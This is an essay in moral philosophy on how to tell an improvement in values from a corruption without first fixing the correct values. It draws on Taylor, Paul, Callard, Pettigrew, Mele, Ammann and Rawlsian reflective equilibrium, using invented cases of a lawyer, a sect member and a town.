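# Judging whether a change in values is an improvement without first fixing the correct values

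## The problem of judging a change in values

People revise their values over a lifetime, and societies do so over generations. Two hundred years ago, millions of Chinese girls had bound feet, the economy of the United States thrived on slavery, and people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021, *Moral progress*). Most people now regard the end of foot-binding and slavery as a gain. Other changes look like decay, and some seem to be the work of someone who stood to profit from them. Philosophers in ethics, and in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), have tried to say what separates these cases. People disagree about which values are correct, and the person whose values have changed often disagrees with whoever is judging the change. This makes it hard to use the obvious method, which is to measure each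 change against a list of correct values. The problem is whether anyone can tell an improvement from a corruption without first settling what belongs on that list.

### What a value is, and when it changes

Here, a value means a standard that a person or group uses in choosing and considers important for more than its usefulness. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor distinguishes such standards from passing preferences by asking what follows if a person stops wanting something. If Taylor no longer wants a strawberry ice cream after lunch, he no longer has that goal, and nothing is wrong. But a person who stopped caring about some other goals would look "insensitive or brutish or morally perverse". Taylor calls these goals strongly evaluated, and goals like the ice cream weakly evaluated. The distinction does not depend on how strong the desire is.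 A hopelessly addicted smoker cannot help wanting cigarettes, but this does not show that he ought to smoke.

Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the contrast with someone eating ice cream on a beach who sees a child drowning. People choose between vanilla and strawberry by what they feel like, but when they put the child before the ice cream, they rank one desire as worthier than another. Taylor applies strong evaluation well beyond morality, to dignity, taste and what makes a life worthwhile. The philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that on so broad a definition, a person convinced of the superiority of their fashion or social class would count as a strong evaluator. Meijer answers that this is Taylor's point. The breadth is useful here because a snob's standards are values too, and limiting the definition to good values would mean deciding in advance what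 the inquiry is supposed to find out.

Groups hold values somewhat differently than individuals do. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, contrasts psychologists, who mostly treat values as stable parts of a personality, with sociologists, who treat them as shared expectations that members of a group cannot simply ignore. These shared expectations can differ from the members' personal values. In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys found low personal support for female genital cutting while the practice remained widespread. One explanation is that people who privately dislike a custom follow it because they believe everyone else approves of it.

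Value change is a lasting change in such standards or in their relative weight. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) describes several forms of it, drawn from a 1967 paper by Nicholas Rescher. People can acquire or abandon a value, apply it to new things, or change the level of achievement that counts as living up to it. A value can also spread through a society or shrink to a few groups within it, and it can rise or fall in importance relative to other values.

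Not every change in conduct is a change in values. A father who stops giving his daughter a remedy because he learns that it harms her has changed a factual belief, but he still values her health. A woman who sees less of her friends because her firm has moved her abroad has had a change of circumstances, and a man who loses interest in jazz for a winter has changed his taste. Changes in values are hardest to distinguish from changes in belief, since van de Poel suggests treating values themselves as beliefs about what is good, which new information or experience may justify revising. On that view, the distinction is between beliefs about what is good and all other beliefs. Redescribing every change in values as a new means to some old end, such as pleasure, explains nothing, because an end that fits whatever a person does is too vague to account for any of it.

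### Three invented cases

Ruth is a lawyer who has long measured her life by her standing in the profession. She takes a year off work to nurse her father. When she returns, she turns down a partnership to keep her evenings for family and friends, and she now thinks time with other people matters more than status. She knew before her year off what she would have to give up as a partner, and she has learned nothing new about it since.

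Sam, a student, joins a sect whose members live together and discourage questions. Two years later, he values obedience to the leader above his own judgement, which he used to prize. He says he is at peace and would not go back.

In a small town, neighbours have for generations shamed children born outside marriage and kept their own children away from them. Over thirty years the shaming stops, and most residents come to think that the children did nothing to deserve it. The town's values have changed, even though a few older people still disapprove and just keep quiet. Nickel allows that people may follow a new norm without adopting the value behind it, as some Norwegians perhaps did in the 1970s when the formal word for "you" went out of use.

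### Why a standard is hard to find

Someone who says that Ruth has improved is claiming more than that she has changed. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016) points out in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress* that claims of moral progress are evaluative claims about changes. They rank a later state above an earlier one, which requires a standard. An observer can apply a standard without accepting it. For example, a visitor to the sect might report that Sam has made great progress by the sect's standards and still think the change was a disaster.

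Even an agreed standard may not produce a ranking. Suppose the earlier Ruth was a more dedicated lawyer, the later Ruth is a better friend, and neither seems better overall. They need not be equal. If they were, any slight improvement in the later Ruth, such as one more kept promise, would make her better than the earlier Ruth, and it may well not. Rønnow-Rasmussen takes this argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who concludes that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par". Some changes in values may be like this, in which case there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they are improvements.

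The most readily available standard for judging a change in a person's values is the values they held before. Most changes look bad by that standard, perhaps because, on Taylor's account, part of holding a value is thinking that one would be the worse for losing it. The earlier Ruth would have said that the later Ruth had given up. The same change looks like a gain by the new values, for much the same reason. There are exceptions, since people sometimes hold values they wish they did not have and are glad to lose. But the verdict ordinarily depends on whether one judges by the old values or the new ones. *Deep disagreement across moral revolutions* (2024) makes a parallel point about societies, that people on either side of a moral revolution assess it by different standards.

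Conviction cannot settle whether a change in values is an improvement, because people on both sides have it. In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) asks, "What breaks the tie?" People raised in imperial China would have seen the point of foot-binding as readily as people elsewhere now see it as torture. Sauer denies that this makes moral knowledge impossible, and compares the sceptical argument to the one that a brain in a vat could not tell from the inside that it was in a vat. He seems right, but anyone who claims moral knowledge still has to support the claim with something other than how sure they feel.

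Could one judge from outside both sets of values? Taylor describes what students want when they ask for "criteria" in a moral dispute. They want considerations that clear-headed people on both sides have to acknowledge and that also suffice to show which side is right. If the rift is deep enough, he grants, whatever would decide the dispute is something that one side does not acknowledge. A psychologist who assesses Sam by the ideal of personal autonomy can reach a firm verdict, but only by relying on an ideal that Sam has given up. (Taylor thinks the demand for criteria misguided, because one can sometimes show that a move from one outlook to another is a gain without them.)

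The psychologist also risks value imposition, which is judging or steering others by values they have no reason of their own to accept. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, notes how often people have used talk of progress to disparage and coerce societies they saw as backward. Sauer replies that we can judge others without intervening. Adults correctly judge that second graders read less well than they do, but they don't use force against them. He is right that a judgement does not justify force, but a smaller difficulty remains, because a judgement based on values Sam has no reason to accept gives him no reason to reconsider. However, judging Sam by a standard he rejects is not value imposition if he has reason of his own to accept it. If he condemns rival sects for forbidding questions, for example, he has a reason to examine his own sect by the same standard.

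Doing without a standard doesn't solve the problem either. Ruth and Sam each came out of an intense period with different priorities, and both approve of the result. Without a standard, there is no basis for judging their cases differently. Nobody could tell learning from manipulation, or from value drift, which is value change that no good reason explains, whether or not anyone notices it. Even calling a change drift requires a standard for what counts as a good reason.

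Present values will count against most proposed changes, so letting them decide every time leads towards moral dogmatism, which means holding values in a way that no reason or experience could alter. If everyone in the town had reasoned this way, the shaming would have continued.

### Procedural and substantive accounts

Much of the literature responds by focusing more on how people come to hold their values than on what those values are. A procedural account judges a change by how it came about, or by whether a specified process would support it. A substantive account judges it at least partly by the content of the old and new values. A proceduralist might ask whether the town's residents ever listened to the people they had shamed. Someone with a substantive account will also ask whether a child can deserve blame for its parents' marital status.

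The critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi has recently defended a procedural account of progress. In Sauer's summary, progress on her view is "about the how, not the what": it is a kind of learning in which a society responds to crises by solving problems it had been unable to address. Sauer argues that such learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. The Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference applied experience to what they took to be a problem, how to murder millions of people. And when a country opens marriage to gay couples, things get better even if nobody has become better at solving problems. A proceduralist can answer the Wannsee example by saying more about what counts as learning, for instance that it must include hearing the people affected. But each such condition makes the account rely more on a view about who matters and why.

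In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), Benedict Lane adapts a classification of procedures that John Rawls devised for justice. A perfect procedure guarantees a good change, and an imperfect one makes a good change more or less likely. In both cases, a standard independent of the procedure determines what counts as good. A pure procedure has no such standard, so whatever results from following it properly counts as progress. A criminal trial is imperfect because it can convict an innocent person, while a fair lottery is pure because only the draw determines the rightful winner.

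Many everyday questions about how a change came about resemble the trial. People who ask whether Sam was free to leave, or had heard the other side, are often looking for evidence about whether his new values are any good. Purely procedural accounts are harder to sustain. Lane examines one based on Philip Kitcher's idea of a well-informed and sympathetic conversation among everyone affected, and finds that it struggles to explain why the results matter morally without appealing to something beyond the conversation. (Some critics go further and hold that every procedure hides a standard.)

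Accounts with openly substantive standards often include a procedural condition too. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell assume a broadly liberal morality but, as Sauer and colleagues report, they count a change as moral progress only if people's moral powers helped to bring it about. A tyrant's death from cancer may be welcome, but it does not meet this condition. The important questions about any account are therefore how much of its verdict depends on content and whether the person judged has reason to accept that content.

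### Moral truth as the standard

A more direct answer is that values improve when they come closer to moral truth. On this view, Ruth has improved if time with others really does matter more than status, whatever she or anyone else thinks. Van de Poel notes that a change may then be progress towards the right moral values, regress away from them, or morally neutral, or the judge may be too unsure of the right values to say.

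Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what people think or feel, has a good deal in its favour. It explains how a whole society can be wrong. It also explains how one's own present values can be wrong, so a realist need not be dogmatic about them. And it fits the way people hold their values, if Taylor is right in the later writings that Meijer discusses. On his account, people take their strong evaluations to respond to something real, and therefore to be open to correction.

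Michael Huemer adds a historical argument for moral realism. Societies have recently moved in a consistent direction, away from torture, slavery and war. He thinks the best explanation is that people have been shedding biases that hid the moral truth, and that the least biased people tend to have the most influence. Against this, Sauer and colleagues cite critics who explain the same trend without moral truths, arguing that liberal values spread because they offer people safety and help them cooperate. This explanation weakens Huemer's argument but does not refute realism, which can rest on other grounds.

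Realism is much less help in telling whether a given change is an improvement. Two residents of the town may both be realists, one certain that shaming the children was wrong and the other certain that the town no longer recognises that sex outside marriage is wrong. They can agree that improvement means approaching the truth and still disagree about whether the town has improved. Sauer would have them state their convictions and argue. He sees nothing objectionable in saying that a fall in infant mortality is progress because it is bad when children die. He is surely right about a case that clear, and no theory of procedures could be more certain than the judgement itself. But many changes in values are far less clear, and Sauer also understands why readers who do not share Buchanan and Powell's liberal outlook may find it unsatisfying to see that outlook simply assumed.

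People therefore want a test they can use while they still disagree about which values are correct. Part of its appeal, according to Lane, is that it would not depend on "a murky epistemology of ultimate moral goals". Another motive is caution. If there has been moral progress, earlier generations were badly wrong about some things, and the present one has little reason to assume it is the exception. A test based on current values would carry forward the mistakes in them.

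A person can want such a test and still believe in moral truth. Rønnow-Rasmussen argues that realists can make sense of moral progress in their own terms, and so can subjectivists, who hold that value depends on people's attitudes. A realist could treat passing the test as evidence that a change has brought someone closer to the truth, while a subjectivist could say that improvement is nothing more than passing the test. Either way, the test has to identify a difference between Ruth and Sam, if there is one, other than the judge's preference for one outcome.

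## Endorsement by the earlier or later self, and how the change came about

A judge can keep their own preferences out of the verdict by asking whether the person whose values changed endorses the new value, meaning that they approve, on reflection, of having it. The change might count as an improvement if the person endorsed the value before acquiring it, if they endorse it afterwards, or only if both are true. These tests are easy to apply, and none requires a list of correct values.

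### Approval beforehand

Some people approve of a change in their values before it happens. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it slightly less. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail will loosen him up. If it does, he will have the values he wanted, and his earlier approval seems a good reason to be pleased for him.

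Ruth and Sam both fail this test, since neither would have approved beforehand of the values they ended up with. Many people will be content with the result for Sam, but the test yields it only because it counts against nearly every change a person did not already want, including changes that came from learning something through an unforeseeable experience.

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, gives a reason to distrust the earlier self's verdict in such cases. Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make the reader a vampire. A friend who has accepted the offer recommends it warmly, and adds that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one. The usual advice for a big decision is to picture each possible future, estimate how good and how likely it is, and choose accordingly. This advice fails here for two reasons. The experience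 is epistemically transformative, meaning that a person has to have it to know what it is like, so the chooser cannot picture the future well enough to value it. It is also personally transformative, meaning that it changes what the person most cares about, so even with an accurate forecast of events the chooser would not know how the new self will feel about them. Paul thinks that having a child, joining the military and emigrating can all be like this.

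The argument applies only to people whose decision depends on what the new life would be like to live, not to a couple who have a child for some other reason. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are beyond imagining. She adds that even if they were, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about their value. People who have nursed a parent could presumably have told Ruth a good deal. Still, if the earlier Ruth did not know what a year of caring for someone would be like, her low opinion of a life arranged around other people deserves less weight.

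A person's approval of a change in their values beforehand does not show that the change was good. War makes some people kinder and others more callous, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out, and someone who could not foresee the effect had no more reason to welcome it than to refuse it. Sometimes there is no definite moment at which to ask whether the person approves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people gradually, starting with a smile or a coffee that is not transformative in itself.

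### Approval afterwards

The later self at least knows what the new values are like to live with. People often consult their later selves in imagination. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, recalls deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should. A fourteen-year-old can reason in the same way that she should conceive now, because she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman asks why this reasoning seems bad when her own seems good.

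If a drug would warp someone's perceptions so that they made disastrous choices and were delighted with them, their future delight is no reason to take the drug. Harman therefore sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence. In the remaining cases, the answer seems to depend on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will be no worse at knowing or evaluating things by then.

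Harman argues that the principle is false. The young mother loves her child, so it is reasonable for her not to wish the child away, even if she accepts that her life would have gone much better if she had waited. At fourteen, before conceiving, she has no child to love and so lacks this reason. Her reasonable preferences change because she comes to love someone new, and she need not have learned anything about which choice was better. (Harman argues similarly, and more controversially, about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become.) Beliefs may be different because they aim at the truth whenever a person holds them, so it can make sense to treat a better informed later belief as an expert's.

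In one of Harman's cases, joining the Army Reserves in peacetime would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and would also lead her to value those traits. Harman denies that expecting to approve of the change is a good reason to join. Similarly, if Ruth's year off deepened her attachment to her family and friends, she has good reason to be glad she took it, but her gladness doesn't show that her new priorities are better than her old ones.

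Pettigrew raises another problem with relying on the later self's endorsement. Suppose someone will read either a bleak novel or a cheerful one, and will afterwards prefer having read that one. The bleak novel would leave them so low that they would give a low rating to having read it, and an even lower one to having read the cheerful novel instead. They would therefore endorse having read the bleak novel, even though they would have been better off with the cheerful one.

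Sam's contentment shows the most serious weakness of later approval. If the sect's methods worked completely, they also changed the standards by which he judges his life, so his approval is one more effect of the treatment. Telling him how the sect did it would not necessarily help. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines someone firmly opposed to adopting a child, whom the government wears down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. They adopt, come to love the child, and say they are happy that the government used these methods when they find out about them. This is a counterexample to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without removing any options. Thaler and Sunstein consider a nudge acceptable if the people it steers are happy with it by their own standards. The new parent is happy with what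 the government did, but its conduct still seems incompatible with respect for the parent's autonomy.

Sam's approval may be unreasonable, as the drug-taker's would be. If so, approval alone does not decide whether a change is an improvement, and someone would have to explain why his approval is less reasonable than Ruth's.

Requiring approval at both times does not help, because Ruth still fails the test, while a recruit who eagerly joins a sect because of a false description and is content once inside passes it. Accepting approval at either time admits Ruth, but it also admits Sam. Pettigrew raises the same difficulty for theories on which people are autonomous if they would endorse their own preferences. What people are disposed to endorse changes along with what they prefer, so such a theory has to specify when they must endorse a preference. If they must endorse it while they have it,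 an addict can count as autonomous, but if they must endorse it earlier, many people who have lived through a transformative experience cannot. Appealing to preferences about which preferences to have does not solve the problem, since those often change too.

### Reasons only partly grasped in advance

Agnes Callard thinks that setting an old self against a new one leaves out the work that people do in between. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she describes Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night and subscribes to the symphony. None of this serves anything he already values, and it takes time and money that his other projects need. If he said that he was doing it for the intrinsic value of music, he would be unconvincing, because he cannot yet appreciate that value. But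 he suspects that the music has value, and he is trying to learn what that value is.

Callard calls this aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. For example, she gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because refusing the food they had cooked went against her commitment to being a good guest. She could see in advance exactly what she would gain, whereas Bill cannot, and he acts on what she calls a proleptic reason. Callard (2018) explains in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that such a reason has a near side, which makes sense to the person now, and a far side, which only the person they are becoming will fully see.

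Callard also argues that approval could not by itself create a new value. If someone asks whether one of her values is worth having while she still holds it, that value biases her answer. If she sets it aside and asks what a person with only her other values should think, the answer is about someone else. And if she concludes that she ought to value something new, she does not yet value it.

That leaves a dilemma, which Callard adapts from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the old ones, the old self already contained the new self. If it doesn't follow, it seems merely to have happened to the person. Callard escapes the dilemma by reversing the usual order of authority. The aspirant looks up to her later self and tries to understand her, and her present efforts succeed or fail by the later self's standards, not her current ones.

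This seems true to how people learn to love music or mathematics, and it improves on prior approval. It also makes the leap that worries Paul look less sudden. Thomason writes in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that people who decide to become parents do not do so abruptly. They imagine parenthood and spend time with children first. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, is harsher. The reviewer grants that Callard describes a real phenomenon, but complains that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them.

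Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, which is the point at issue here. If readers mistake the later self's authority for a general rule, Sam could appeal to it. He may have joined with a faint sense that devotion was valuable, struggled to feel it, and looked up to older members who already did. Whether he was an aspirant or a victim then depends partly on whether that devotion really was valuable. Ruth is probably not an aspirant, since she did not take her year off in order to change her priorities.

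### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a group of past, present and future selves, and neither the earlier nor the later self's values settle the decision alone. Each self assigns every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly that self values it. For each outcome, the present self takes a weighted average of these utilities. If an option's outcome is uncertain, the present self multiplies the average for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. It then chooses the option with the highest score.

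His main example is Aneri, who has two job offers, one as a trainee police officer and one as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, though not enough to enjoy police work. She also knows that recruits tend to take on the values of the job. By her present values, police work has a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work a 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are and the job will still get a 5. Leave her past selves out, and let w be the weight of her present self, so that her future self gets 1 − w:

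Police: 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w

Conservation: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

Police work comes out ahead whenever w, the weight given to Aneri's present self, is below 5/7, or about 0.71. Raising w from 0.7 to 0.75 lowers the score for police work from 5.1 to 4.75. Aneri should therefore join in the first case but not in the second, even though nothing else about her or the jobs has changed.

The calculation also assumes that both selves measure utility on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining utilities from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. One standard remedy is to imagine being each self and judge which position is better, but Paul's argument suggests that people often cannot imagine their future selves well enough to do this.

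How should Aneri set the weights? Counting all selves equally looks fair, but Pettigrew shows that it has an ugly consequence. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either resist, which makes things slightly better, or learn to like things as they are. Resistance has a utility of 4 for the past, present and future selves alike. Adapting has a utility of 2 for the past and present selves and 12 for the future one, who has come to approve of the oppression. The averages are 4 for resisting and about 5.3 for adapting, so the person should adapt. Pettigrew finds such advice monstrous in some cases, and in milder ones a recipe for selling out. (Philosophers call preferences that people form by adjusting to restricted options adaptive preferences.)

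He therefore proposes giving more weight to selves whose values resemble those of the present self. This fits Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who signs away the estates he will inherit to the peasants who farm them, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it if he later loses his ideals. But a young reactionary who feared becoming generous could use the same reasoning to bind himself. This method protects present values whatever they are, and the more a change would alter someone's outlook, the less their later opinion of it counts. If Ruth had used it at the start, she would have discounted the later self who could have told her what she was missing.

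Pettigrew also mentions giving no weight to a self with impermissible values, such as one who has come to value oppression. That would deal with the worst cases, but it requires a prior view about which values are impermissible. His method is meant for making choices and may work well for that. It is less suited to judging a change in values, because utility measures how well someone's life suits their values, and a skilled manipulator can make the two match.

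### How the change came about

None of this takes into account how the later self came to exist. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that this history matters in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), using an example of two colleagues. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who values her work above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight, erasing whatever competes with them. Unaware of this, Beth wakes up eager to work, reflects on her new priorities and approves of them wholeheartedly.

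Ann and Beth now have the same values, and each endorses them, so a test of their present states of mind cannot distinguish them. Yet Mele holds that Ann's values are autonomously hers and Beth's are not, because Ann developed her values while she was able to examine and revise them, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do so. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the abilities that matter in this debate as those of critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. Harry Frankfurt denied that history matters. On his view, if a person now fully identifies with a value, it is theirs however they came by it. This view has some plausibility, since everyone's values start from genes and an upbringing they did not choose. But an ordinary upbringing usually leaves people able to question what it taught them, and Beth had no chance to question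 the change before it was complete.

John Christman tries to say what kind of history is acceptable. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) he asks whether a person who attended to the way a desire developed would have resisted that process. A lack of resistance counts only if nothing inhibited the person's self-reflection and that reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work he asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from the trait on learning how it arose. Both tests concern the process, which improves on asking whether the person approves of the result. The earlier Ruth would have disliked where she ended up, but she might have had no complaint about how she got there, since nobody deceived her or cut her off from other opinions. Sam's sect clearly inhibited reflection, because it discouraged questions.

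Without the extra conditions, Pettigrew's adoptive parent would pass, having learned about the government's methods and not minded. The conditions let Christman reply that emotional blackmail may have impaired the parent's reflection at the time. The case is harder to judge if the parent reflects clearly now, because the love for the child is real and a good reason to be glad, even though it came from the manipulation.

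Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, proposes a related account in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, prompted by AI systems' growing ability to affect what people value. Ammann calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, and illustrates this with two people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel at first, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he hears what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case cannot be the new value itself.

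Ammann says the difference lies in how far the person directs the change (self-determination) and how well they can correct course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it while it is happening. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back. Both features come in degrees, and Ammann allows for cases that are neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Ammann treats the account as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education.

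Those are difficult cases for it. Small children direct very little of what they come to value, and few people think that teaching them kindness is illegitimate. Requiring the ability to correct course is also too strict if it means being able to go back. Paul stresses that having a child is irreversible, and a parent whose priorities change in the first month cannot pause the process to think it over. Perhaps people should only have to remain able to question their new values, even where they cannot undo what produced them. Ruth does well by that standard, and Sam does badly as long as the sect discourages questions.

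If it counts against a new value that people adopted it without examining it, it counts equally against an old value they adopted the same way. The town's residents grew up with the shaming, and most of them probably never examined it. A critic who objects that they changed their minds by drifting along with the times should therefore also ask how they came to accept the shaming.

### Owning a value and being right to hold it

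Mele's and Christman's accounts are about whether a person's values are their own, so they don't show that Ruth has improved and Sam has not. Ammann explicitly separates whether a change is legitimate from whether it is good, and doubts that the second question is even clear, because the change alters the framework for answering it.

Another of Mele's characters shows that a change in values can be a person's own and still be for the worse. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, but sometimes felt guilty about it. He thought conventional morality was for weaklings, so he deliberately hardened himself until the guilt was gone. Nobody manipulated him, and he could have stopped. His cruelty is thoroughly his own, yet he clearly became a worse person. Conversely, the adoptive parent's devotion to the child has a disgraceful origin but may still be a change for the better. Ammann likewise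 accepts that a change with good results can be illegitimate. Pressing a magic button that turned everyone against war would be illegitimate, however good the result, unless the people affected could back out. This rule has much in its favour for people who want to change others' values, because it doesn't depend on their being right about which changes are good.

How a person's values changed can still be evidence of whether the change was an improvement. People who can ask questions, hear objections and change course have more chances to notice a mistake, so the values they keep may be more trustworthy than values that were never questioned. How much more depends on how they used those chances. Ruth was free to reconsider throughout, but grief or exhaustion could have changed her priorities without making her choice less free. Her history removes one reason to distrust the change, but it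 doesn't settle whether time with other people matters more than status.

Sam's history gives others a reason to discount his approval, because he would probably approve of whatever the sect had taught him. It does not show that obedience is a bad thing to value. Another man might visit a monastery for years, read its critics, spend a long trial period free to leave, and finally come to value obedience to his abbot above his own judgement. He would hold the same value as Sam, but his history gives no more reason for doubt than Ruth's. To judge whether he is right to hold that value, others would have to look at the reasons for and against obedience, and at how it fits with his other beliefs.

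## Reflective equilibrium: agreement between judgements and principles

Moral philosophers most often use the method of reflective equilibrium to check how a value fits with a person's other beliefs. A person is in reflective equilibrium when their judgements and principles agree, after they have revised each in light of the other. Nelson Goodman proposed an early form of the method for logic, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* On Goodman's account, people amend a rule if it allows an inference they cannot accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Rawls gave the method its name and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He looked for principles of justice that fit people's moral judgements, but he also expected good principles to change some of those judgements.

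### How the method works

The method starts from considered judgements, which are the moral judgements a person makes when informed, calm and without a personal stake in the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's idea was that people should have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. In the town, suppose a man would have to share an inheritance if his father's other son counted as family. His judgement about whether the boy deserves shaming is left out because he has a stake in the answer. Considered judgements can be about a single case or a general rule.

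These conditions are disputed. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a set of teaching notes, points out that outrage may be a better guide to serious wrongdoing than calm is. It suggests including all judgements and treating the reasons for distrusting some of them as further beliefs that can also be revised. Rawls also excluded judgements made with little confidence. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects to this with an example. Two principles each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone hesitantly accepts all ten verdicts of the first principle, and accepts only one verdict of the second, but with complete confidence. If hesitant judgements don't count, the second principle is favoured, although the first does better in nine of the ten cases. This matters for changes in values because a new value often begins as a hesitant doubt. The first residents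 who felt uneasy about the shaming were probably not confident, so Rawls's condition would have excluded their unease before anyone could examine it.

Next, the person proposes principles that would explain their considered judgements and extend to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other, repeating this until no conflicts remain. The method has no rule for which to revise, and no judgement or principle is permanently exempt from revision. Rawls calls even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance "provisional fixed points".

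If the person considers only principles that roughly match what they already think, the result is a narrow reflective equilibrium, a tidier version of their existing views. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against each. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed this into the version most people now use, in which considered judgements, moral principles and background theories have to fit together. The background theories include views about what a person is, what morality does for a society, and how societies work.

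Background theories add nothing if they rest on the very judgements they are meant to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle to that effect. They defend it with two theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But if their only reason for denying responsibility is the original conviction, the argument is circular. Daniels therefore proposes an independence constraint, which requires a significant part of the judgements supporting the background theories to be different from those supporting the principles. He compares this to how scientists tell a law from an accidental regularity, by checking whether the regularity fits with connected theories that have evidence of their own.

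D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy the constraint artificially by holding back some judgements at first and using them later to support a background theory. Knight replies that this misunderstands the constraint. If a judgement supports the principles, it counts towards them, and the constraint prevents anyone from counting it again for the background theory.

Nobody could consider every principle and every argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone ever reaches the ideal. He compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals, and claimed that this came closer to the ideal without achieving it.

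### Using the method to judge a change

Rawls and Daniels designed the method to justify what a person believes at one time. One can use it to judge a change by asking whether the method would have given someone with the old values reason to adopt the new ones. The person need not have gone through the steps. Beisbart and Brun suggest reading the process as a reconstruction of how someone could have reached their view through a series of adjustments. The test can therefore apply to a town that changed without much discussion. If the change passes, the residents' earlier views gave them a reason to change, but they may not have changed for that reason. If they were merely copying the next town, the change could still be value drift.

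Thirty years ago, most residents judged that children born outside marriage deserved to be shamed. Suppose they also judged that a thief's son deserved no blame for the theft. Someone then proposes the principle that nobody deserves blame for what another person did. This explains the judgement about the thief's son but conflicts with the one about the children. The residents could give up their judgement about the children, or they could keep it and limit the principle to crimes committed by relatives. Either choice would bring them into narrow equilibrium.

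Background theories can favour one of these choices over the other. Suppose the residents do not punish toddlers for breaking things or blame a sick man for missing work, and they conclude that people deserve blame only for what they could control. This theory satisfies the independence constraint because it rests on judgements that have nothing to do with marriage. It also counts against shaming the children, who had no control over their birth. A defender of the custom might reply that children inherit their parents' guilt, but if the only support for that claim is the conviction that these children deserve shaming, the claim gives the conviction no independent support. A better defence is that shaming the children deters other couples. The residents could investigate whether it does, but this defence no longer depends on the children deserving it.

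So the change does well on this test, for reasons the earlier residents already had. This is an advantage over the psychologist's assessment of Sam, which relies on an ideal of autonomy he has given up. One can also run the test in reverse, by asking whether the present residents' beliefs give them any reason to bring the shaming back. If both starting points lead to the same conclusion, the verdict doesn't depend on siding with the old values or the new.

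How much change the test can approve depends on how freely people may revise their judgements. Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative version of the method from a radical one. On the conservative version, people revise their judgements only to remove conflicts among them, and they choose which to keep by how strongly they were initially committed to each. DePaul remarks that a machine might be able to do the rest once the initial judgements are in place. On the radical version, people may revise any judgement, however firmly held, when reflection leads them to, and someone might even convert to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. Experiences other than philosophical argument can legitimately influence these revisions.

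The conservative version gives little support to Ruth's change. Ranking status above time with other people wasn't contradictory, so she had no conflict to remove. On the radical version, her year of nursing a parent can count in favour of the change. Knight, who defends this version, gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of Black working-class women. The film contains no philosophy, but it may correct for the narrow range of influences that formed his views. Nursing might do the same for Ruth, who has spent her adult life among lawyers.

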